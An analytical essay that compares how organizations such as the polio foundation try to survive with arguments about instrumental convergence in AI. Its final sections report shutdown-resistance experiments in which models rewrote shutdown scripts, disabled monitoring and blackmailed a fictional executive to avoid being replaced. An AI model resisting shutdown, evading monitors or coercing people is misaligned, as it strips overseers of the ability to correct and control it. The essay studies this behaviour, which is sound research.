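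Freedom to Marry belongs at the bottom right, so its closing tells us little about its leaders' motives. The Maternal Health Initiative is more informative, because its founders could probably have kept their program funded but closed it because it did too little good. That is evidence that they were reasoning from the mission, although two founders with other options have less to lose than a large staff would.

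Under selection for persistence, by contrast, organizations protect themselves only because those with protective habits outlasted the rest, so they should behave in much the same way in all four situations. A charity that has always held three years' reserves would go on holding them even if its work was finished or its staff could easily find other jobs. This would be true whether its trustees cared about the mission, cared about their friends on the staff, or had never thought about why the reserves exist.

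### What members stand to lose

People stay in organizations for more than pay. In their 1961 article *Incentive Systems*, Peter Clark and James Q. Wilson assumed that every organization must offer people something in return for their time or money. They called rewards with a money value, such as wages, material incentives. Solidary incentives come from taking part, and include company, status and a sense of belonging. Purposive incentives come from the organization's stated aims, as when someone joins a reform group because she wants honest elections.

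On this theory, staff who work for wages can accept any mission as long as they are paid. Members who join for companionship can accept a new purpose if it is respectable and doesn't set them against each other. Only people who joined for the original purpose lose what they came for when it changes.

The same distinction makes it harder to test whether people are motivated by member interest or mission reasoning. Severance pay can replace lost wages, but a circle of friends who met through a local chapter is harder to replace. Someone who cares only about the organization's purpose loses something from its closure only if the purpose suffers, so both motives predict the same behavior for that person.

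Company takeovers provide some of the best evidence on material incentives, because a chief executive about to retire has little to lose if someone buys the company. Dirk Jenter and Katharina Lewellen found in *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (2015) that successful takeover bids were sharply more common when the target's chief executive was close to 65. Buyers paid similar premiums for companies with younger chief executives, so those near retirement do not seem to have sold cheaply in order to leave. Some companies probably stayed independent because that suited their younger chief executives.

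Many companies also promise their executives a large payment, called a golden parachute, if they lose their jobs in a takeover. This is the nearest business equivalent to guaranteeing someone's job before asking whether the organization should continue. In *Golden Parachutes and the Wealth of Shareholders* (2014), Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found that companies with parachutes were more likely to receive takeover offers, but that their shareholders received lower premiums. The parachutes may not have caused the offers, since a board that expects a sale may be more willing to grant them. The lower premiums suggest that executives protected from personal loss may stop resisting bad offers as well as good ones, so this protection does not guarantee that they will serve the owners' goal.

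Comparable studies of charities are hard to find, but in one case the national officers of the Arthritis and Rheumatism Foundation were willing to merge with O'Connor's polio foundation and their chapters refused. This suggests that salaries were not what kept the charity independent. If they were, we would expect more resistance from headquarters than from the chapters, which in health charities of that period relied mostly on volunteers. However, the officers may have expected good posts in the merged organization.

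According to Baghdady and Maddock, the chapters cited differences in organizational structure and methods of operation. Those reasons sound more like attachment to a familiar way of working together than concern for the mission, such as a worry that a foundation with several diseases to fight might neglect arthritis. As with the administrators of large wikis, members can have their own interest in an organization without being paid.

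### The needs of the organization as such

The sociologist Philip Selznick thought that organizations come under pressure to protect themselves, whatever their mission and whatever their members want. In a 1948 article he listed needs that he believed every organization has, among them security against outside threats, stable lines of authority and continuity of policy. Like Bostrom's instrumental goals, these needs do not depend on any particular purpose, but Selznick derived them from the fact that organizations are designed as tools yet consist of people, who have commitments of their own and do not simply do what the design requires. *The Concept of Organization*, an essay on how sociologists use the term, calls this the "recalcitrance of the tools of action" and contrasts it with the free choice assumed in plans and programs.

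Selznick's main case, in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), was the Tennessee Valley Authority. Private power companies opposed the Authority, so it needed local allies. It ran its farm program through the extension services of the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the Farm Bureau, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. Selznick called this cooptation, which means bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to avert a threat to its stability or existence. The farm interests defended the Authority in Washington. In return, according to Selznick, the Authority sided with them against other New Deal farm agencies and gave up its policy of keeping a wide strip of public land around its reservoirs.

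One weakness of this explanation is that it relies on the Authority's needs instead of the motives of the people who made the decision. The alliance may have helped the Authority survive, but that doesn't show that anyone formed it for that reason. Harcourt Morgan, the director in charge of the farm program, was a former president of the University of Tennessee and believed in working through the colleges. He might have done the same even if nobody had threatened the Authority.

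Selznick's theory also implies that officials will defend an organization even when they have nothing personal at stake. The chief executives who let their companies go as they neared 65 are evidence against this, at least in business. The implication may be truer of organizations that people have come to value for their own sake. *Leading Amidst Competing Technical and Institutional Demands*, a chapter on Selznick's later work, emphasizes that an organization has both a technical and an institutional side. Officials can give up a tool for doing a job more easily than an institution that has become part of who they are.

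### Can a group reason about its own survival?

For an organization to pursue survival for the sake of its mission, someone must reason from the mission to the need to survive. Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be agents over and above their individual members. Their standard for agency is modest. Pettit illustrates it with a robot that scans a table for bottles lying on their sides and stands them up, adjusting its movements to each bottle's size, shape and distance. The robot has a goal in the sense that it brings about the same result in varying conditions.

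A group has to combine its members' judgments before it can act like this, and majority voting can combine them badly. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives an example in which three judges must decide whether to order a retrial. They must order one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
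|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Every judge is consistent, but a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial and a majority still votes to grant the retrial. If the judges voted on each ground and drew the conclusion from the results, they would refuse the retrial.

A charity's trustees can get into the same position. Suppose three trustees agree that their charity should stay open if its original work is unfinished or if there is a new job it could do better than anyone else. Only trustee A thinks the original work is unfinished, only B thinks there is such a job, and C thinks neither. They vote two to one to stay open, although two of the three think the original work is finished and two of the three think there is no such job. All three reasoned from the charity's mission, and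 none was trying to protect a salary.

The problem gets worse as the number of possible reasons grows. If five trustees each accept a different reason for continuing and reject the other four, they vote unanimously to continue, although they would reject each reason four to one if they voted on it separately. A charity with a broad purpose has more such reasons. The bias would favor closing if the trustees had agreed that any one of several grounds was enough to close, but boards that are not already planning to close have little cause to list such grounds.

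List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can always avoid such inconsistencies on connected questions if it accepts any consistent set of opinions the members might hold, gives every member equal weight, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up at least one of these conditions. The trustees could vote only on the reasons and accept whatever follows, but they would then close the charity even though two of the three think it should stay open.

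Letting one person decide also avoids the inconsistency, because it no longer gives everyone's views equal weight. O'Connor ran his foundation more or less this way. But then the reasoning and the goals that guide it are mostly his.

### Giving up the goal in order to survive

An agent that values survival only as a means to its goal should also protect that goal. Suppose the owner of Omohundro's chess robot will either dismantle it or reprogram it to play only checkers, and lets it choose. A robot that cares only about playing chess has no reason to prefer being reprogrammed, because it will play no chess either way. If it cares about chess being played, no matter who plays, and dismantling it would free parts for another chess robot, it should choose being dismantled.

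An organization that drops its goal in order to survive does not fit instrumental convergence as Omohundro and Bostrom stated it, because in their account survival is a means to the goal. Members' interests explain this behavior more easily, since their salaries and friendships seldom depend on which mission the organization has.

Mission reasoning can, however, justify sacrificing part of an organization's mission, as long as the mission gains more from the organization's survival than it loses. For example, a housing charity might be able to house 100 families next year but have an even chance of running out of money before it houses any. If a donor offers to guarantee its budget on the condition that it spends 30 percent on a museum, the charity should accept, because it would house 70 families for certain instead of 50 on average. It should refuse if the donor asks for more than half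 of the budget. By this reasoning, the Tennessee Valley Authority's bargain was justified if dams and electricity were its main purpose, but may not have been if conservation mattered as much.

It also matters whether an organization has already reached its goal. The Townsend movement had not won its pension when its members began to put the organization first, so they neglected a goal that they could still have pursued. Once a vaccine had beaten polio in the United States, little of the polio foundation's original goal was left, so a new mission took little away from it. But judged by that goal, the foundation's survival also mattered little, apart from helping existing patients and finishing the vaccinations. O'Connor had hired a planner and commissioned national surveys to prepare for a future that the fight against American polio did not require.

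The polio foundation's stated goal cannot explain its effort to survive, although the case does not show an agent betraying its goal. To explain that effort as a way of serving its mission, one has to find a larger goal that the foundation had not yet reached.

### Was O'Connor's goal broader than polio?

After an organization changes its mission, someone can always find a broader goal that covers both the old mission and the new one. A defender of the foundation can say, for example, that its real goal was always Americans' health and that polio was only the place to start. To explain the change of diseases, that goal should have been visible beforehand, guided the choice of a new mission, and left the foundation free to close if closing served the goal better.

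The record before the change is mixed. The foundation's stated mission was a narrow one, "to lead, direct, and unify the fight" against paralytic polio, but Baghdady and Maddock report that it was already funding research in cell biology and on disorders of the central nervous system. Such research could help with many diseases, though a charity interested only in polio also had reason to pay for it.

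The organization had enlarged its purpose once before. Dartmouth Medicine's *The Man in the Middle* describes how the foundation's predecessor ran a rehabilitation resort for polio patients at Warm Springs, Georgia. In 1934 its supporters held 6,000 balls on Roosevelt's birthday and raised over $1 million. This unexpected success led the trustees to aim at eradicating polio instead of just running the resort. They enlarged the goal because they had found a way to raise more money than the old one needed. After the vaccine, O'Connor also had the means to raise money before he had a new goal. Defeating polio would also have helped the kind of patients who came to Warm Springs, but preventing birth defects did nothing for people paralyzed by polio.

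When O'Connor and his colleagues met in the Bahamas to choose a new mission, he named three obligations to the American people: to finish polio, expand professional education and expand virus research. The last two are activities the foundation was good at rather than improvements in anyone's health. But a director who wanted to do the most for health would also have considered what the foundation did well, so this is only weak evidence against the broader goal.

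O'Connor's claim that closing the foundation would be a "criminal disservice" is the best test of whether the broader goal left room for closing. He supported it by listing the foundation's experience, talent, popularity, community ties and scientific know-how. The argument works only if closing would have wasted these things. Much of the talent and know-how could have moved elsewhere, as William Clark did in 1964 when he left to lead the reorganized arthritis charity. The community ties would have been harder to transfer. The foundation could not rely on its popularity even if it stayed open, because contributions began to fall once the vaccine worked.

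Several other health agencies invited the foundation to run their organizations. This supports O'Connor better, because it shows that people with their own causes to protect thought the foundation had rare abilities. But he could also have sent its staff and money to those agencies and closed it. His planners' short list had four health problems for the foundation to take on, and did not include giving its resources away. That omission is hard to explain if the foundation was only a means to better health.

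Salary does not seem to explain it either. According to Dartmouth Medicine, O'Connor took no pay from the foundation until years later, though he usually traveled in limousines and sometimes in a private railroad car. The magazine does not give the year his salary began, so it does not entirely rule out pay as a motive in 1958. But he had been a successful Wall Street lawyer and worked for the foundation for years without needing its money.

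In Clark and Wilson's terms, his rewards were probably solidary and purposive. He said he had started to enjoy the work, and he was used to getting his way. He thought committees existed to help you do what you wanted, and that you should fire any that didn't. His daughter caught polio in 1950, which gave him a personal reason to defeat the disease but no obvious reason to work on birth defects afterward.

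O'Connor most likely wanted both to improve people's health and to keep doing so through an organization he controlled. Both motives favored continuing, so his decision cannot show which was stronger. His handover of the arthritis program doesn't show this either, because he gave up only part of the organization.

Other people needed the foundation for their own reasons. Virologists wanted grants, employees wanted wages, and many volunteers wanted to be of service. Their final goals differed, but they shared the instrumental goal of keeping the foundation going. Instrumental convergence therefore describes these people better than it describes the foundation itself. Few of them had as strong a reason to keep the foundation focused on polio, so they could accept a new purpose.

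## What the comparison shows about artificial agents

People cite organizations both for and against the idea that advanced AI will be dangerous. In his 2017 talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as old, slow artificial intelligences. Whatever a company's overt purpose, it needs revenue to survive, so companies with nothing else in common all pursue money. This is a weak test of instrumental convergence, because making money is usually what a company is for. Charities and government agencies, for which money is only a means to a mission, are a better test, and some of them have closed by choice.

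The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in *WTF?* (2017) that financial markets are already a rogue AI, because companies told to maximize shareholder value do so at the expense of workers and everyone else. He objects to the goal that people chose. A machine with a badly chosen goal could do great harm without trying to preserve itself, so this parallel supports a different worry from instrumental convergence.

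Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues from selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He expects companies and armies to compete by deploying AI systems, copying the most successful ones and giving them more to do. Systems that gain influence would then spread even if no developer wanted them to. An essay on an internet forum makes the stronger claim that self-perpetuation is the only real drive. That doesn't follow from selection, since things can last without doing anything to protect themselves. Hendrycks's argument is more careful because he identifies who does the selecting, but the result depends on what those companies and armies reward.

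### Why corporations have not taken over

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) uses corporations to argue against the usual case for AI catastrophe, which is that superhuman systems whose goals differ from ours will seek power and push humanity aside. Corporations already do things far beyond any individual, have goals that differ from humanity's, and seek power. By the same reasoning, they should have ruined us, yet people and other organizations keep the problems they cause more or less under control. If that reasoning fails for corporations, it may fail for AI too.

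*Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that Grace chose the wrong organizations. The most powerful AI systems should be compared with the most powerful organizations, and the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. This comparison is less reassuring, since governments have killed millions of people, although humanity has survived them so far. A commenter in the forum discussion *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* suggested that some people who fear AI would say that corporations scare them almost as much.

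A better reply is that people can restrain organizations in ways that may not work on AI systems. A company that attempted something monstrous would need many employees to go along with it, and courts could seize its assets. An AI system that could do all its own work and obtain its own computing power would have no employees who could refuse. Grace's comparison is therefore more convincing if AI systems spend decades working inside ordinary institutions than if they quickly become independent of people.

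Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI, also considers corporations poor models of superintelligence. A company can divide up a large job, but it can't redesign its employees' brains or combine the employees into a mind much cleverer than the best of them. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a team of about 50,000 people who voted on their moves with help from strong young players. The difference between companies and a superintelligence affects how well an agent could protect itself and how much damage it could do, but not whether it has a reason to protect itself.

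### Whether only evolved beings try to survive

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that survival drives belong to living things. An organism must keep rebuilding itself to stay alive, and natural selection has eliminated those that made no effort to do so. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text for people and takes its goals from their requests. Heylighen concludes that it has no drive of its own to survive or compete for resources.

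Omohundro's chess robot has no such drive either, and stays on only to play chess. Heylighen objects that instrumental convergence assumes a machine that can score every possible outcome, which no real computer could do because there are too many. The objection is fair against a perfect maximizer, but a charity director can see the need for reserves without scoring every possible future, and a machine could reason in the same way.

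Organizations fit Heylighen's theory better than one might expect of something people design, because they contain evolved beings and have to keep replacing their money and staff. In these respects they are closer to animals than to language models, so if Heylighen is right, we can learn little about AI from their efforts to survive.

### From useful to pursued

Thorstad disputes Bostrom's inference that agents will pursue something because it is useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Knowing that an agent wants some of a thing also doesn't tell us how much it will sacrifice to get more. Most people want to be paid, but few would steal, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. An argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that artificial agents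 would go to that last extreme, and Thorstad finds no adequate defense of it.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and calculates what such an agent would choose. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one would destroy it. When there are more options or several stages, he finds biases toward actions that leave less to chance, toward keeping one's present desires, and toward actions that lead to more choices later.

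The bias toward keeping desires is the closest match to Bostrom's list. Suppose an agent will soon choose between tea and coffee, and could first alter its desires so that it would certainly choose tea. The possible outcomes are tea with its old desires, coffee with its old desires, and tea with its new ones. If each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all.

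Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, and his third bias, toward choices that leave more choices later, can even work against it. Suppose that in each round of a game of up to five rounds, an agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of destruction, to reach the next round. Five of its six possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to adopt any plan will probably take the risk. Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources either, and concludes that the thesis is "mostly false". In *Instrumental Convergence?*, an earlier draft discussed online, he said that two of his biases conflict over plans to gain power, since such plans offer more choices but leave more to chance, and that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

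*The Veto Variable* (2026) answers that the argument for staying switched on does not depend on a bias across random desires. If a goal takes time to achieve, shutting the agent down early leaves less of it done. This holds for agents with a definite task, and people build AI systems, like organizations, to do particular things. Gallow's result therefore does more damage to claims about all possible minds than to the case of the chess robot. But the reply applies only until the task is finished, and it does not establish how much the agent would give up to keep running.

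There are also mathematical arguments that most goals favor staying on, the best known by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. Very roughly, being off is one outcome, while being on leads to many. If staying on leads to four possible outcomes, being off is a fifth, and each is equally likely to be an agent's favorite, the agent will want to stay on 80 percent of the time. Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which engineers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most agents should now choose Dreamland, which would easily solve the problem. If they would instead see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, then counting states is not a good guide to what they want.

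Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a limited version of the thesis. He treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about. If a surviving agent could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have followed its destruction, then survival gives it every option that destruction would and usually more. Real choices are rarely this simple, because most ways of gaining power rule out other options. Tarsney also proves that no ranking of situations by power can predict in every case what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent that finds most outcomes acceptable will want the power to prevent a few disasters, whereas one that finds most outcomes worthless will want the power to secure the few it values.

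Tarsney thinks the instrumental convergence thesis predicts much more about an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal. It may predict little about an agent with many competitors, for which seeking more power is risky. Organizations are in the second situation, so his account would lead us to expect their mixed record. That record can't show what an agent would do if it had no serious rivals.

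### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

Since 2025, researchers have put language models in situations where continuing a task conflicts with being switched off. The most comprehensive of these studies, according to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), is by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of math problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

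OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time when they had no instruction to allow it. When the researchers told the models to comply, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when told that the shutdown mattered more than the current task, but only 2 percent of the time when told that it took priority over "literally any other instruction."

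Accounts of these experiments differ, perhaps because Chin is describing another version of the test. He reports that Grok 4 still interfered about 90 percent of the time under a strict instruction. He also describes earlier trials by Palisade Research, in which o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to comply and 7 of 100 with one. Anthropic's Claude models and Google's Gemini models almost always complied under the same conditions.

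The main dispute is over how the models interpreted their instructions. If someone asks for a set of answers and then mentions an interruption, it is unclear which matters more, so a model that carries on may be trying to obey. Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the resistance in three leading models by adding to the strict instruction an explanation of how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next task. Telling the models that they had to stop because a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it.

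Ambiguity explains the high figures without an instruction well, but it explains Grok 4's 72 percent less well. Thorstad points out that most of the trouble came from one of 13 models, that the study used a single task, and that carrying on would have caused no harm. These are good reasons not to infer a catastrophe from the study, but weaker reasons to be reassured, because developers have since released more capable models and an operator in an emergency may not have time to find the right wording.

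In June 2025 Anthropic published a more elaborate test of 16 models from several companies. Each model worked as an office assistant in a fictional firm and found emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. According to Chin, several models tried to blackmail the executive. The researchers had removed less harmful ways for a model to achieve its goal, and they had not seen such behavior in real use. Telling models not to blackmail anyone made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its written reasoning treated the situation as real, so tests that a model recognizes as tests may understate the problem.

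### When a request to stop is also information

Some researchers have tried to prove that shutdown resistance is hard to avoid. The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed in 2024 that, under six assumptions, an agent will try to stop anyone from pressing its off button if it expects to do better by staying on. Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns when people ask it to stop.

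In a hypothetical example, an agent thinks that continuing its work has a 95 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 5 percent chance of doing 100 units of harm. The expected result is +4.5, so it prefers to continue. Then its operators ask it to stop. It takes this as a sign that they have noticed something wrong and raises its estimate of the chance of harm to 20 percent. The expected result is now −12, so it prefers to shut down. The request has this effect only if the agent cares about the harm that worries its operators and trusts their judgment. A robot that cares only about chess would not want to stop playing because of what it learned from the request.

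Another approach is to train agents not to care how long they run. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues on agents that collect coins in simple grid games. In his example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it to get more coins, but an agent trained to be neutral is equally likely to choose either length. It then collects as many coins as it can in the time it has. This neutrality lowers performance, because a longer run is often worth having. A founder can write a closing date into an organization's charter but has no comparable control over what its future staff will want.

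### What corresponds to the four processes

The explanations of Michels and Parkinson do not carry over to a language model, because it has no members with salaries, pensions or friendships to protect. For the same reason, much of the best evidence that people keep organizations going for their own benefit, such as the behavior of chief executives facing takeovers, is not a precedent for AI. The employees and investors of an AI company do have such interests, as they would at any company.

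The argument that an organization must survive to carry out its mission applies most directly to artificial agents, since a model can reason explicitly that it must keep running to finish a task. If this reasoning leads models to resist shutdown, they should resist less when the task matters less or when stopping is part of the task. Test results mostly fit this prediction. In 2024, Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o1 a strongly worded goal and evidence that its operators would soon replace it. According to Chin, o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5 percent of tests, but in less than 1 percent without the strong wording. Resistance also tends to fall when models are given clear shutdown instructions.

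Palisade found that models resisted more when told that they would never run again. This fits less well with the idea that models resist shutdown to protect their task, because a temporary shutdown would have interrupted the math problems just as much. DeepMind's models, by contrast, stopped resisting when told that their replacement was permanent. The instructions differed, so neither result is decisive. A clearer test would let a model finish its work before the shutdown, because a model that still resisted could not be protecting the task.

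Selection works differently on models than on organizations. Training repeatedly adjusts the same system and keeps the changes that improve its score, so it can build up complicated behavior in a way that the closing of weak charities cannot. It rewards performance rather than survival, but Palisade's researchers suggest that training on math and coding may reward models for getting around obstacles, which could include a shutdown script. Developers can also reward compliance. The large differences between companies' models suggest that such choices matter more than anything common to all language models.

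The market then keeps the models that people use. Customers have little use for software that won't stop when told to, so the market may favor obedience, much as it favored reliable organizations in Hannan and Freeman's theory. Hendrycks worries that competition will also push companies to supervise their systems less, because supervision is slow and expensive. Together, these pressures could produce models that reliably stop on command but have fewer people watching them.

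Outsiders can keep a model running even if it does nothing to protect itself. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users attached to it complained, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026. Firms that rely on a particular model also have an interest in keeping it available, as suppliers and clients do in keeping an agency open. Because this process doesn't require the model to have goals, it is the part of the organizational record that applies most easily to current AI.

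Language models also learn by imitating human writing, an influence with no real counterpart in organizations. That writing is full of people who fear death and fictional machines that fight their operators. A model might therefore protect itself because characters in its position usually do, without having reasoned that survival would help it complete a task. Imitation can also make models safer. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values from the same texts. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, it refused on moral grounds, though answering a hypothetical question is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

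Anthropic's later attempts to fix the blackmail problem provide better evidence for the influence of texts. Chin reports that training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent in one test, and that newer Claude models score at or near zero on the original test. Because the training combined the principles with the stories, the result does not show how much the stories contributed. Anthropic's researchers also found other misconduct by AI models in high-stakes tests, including secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud.
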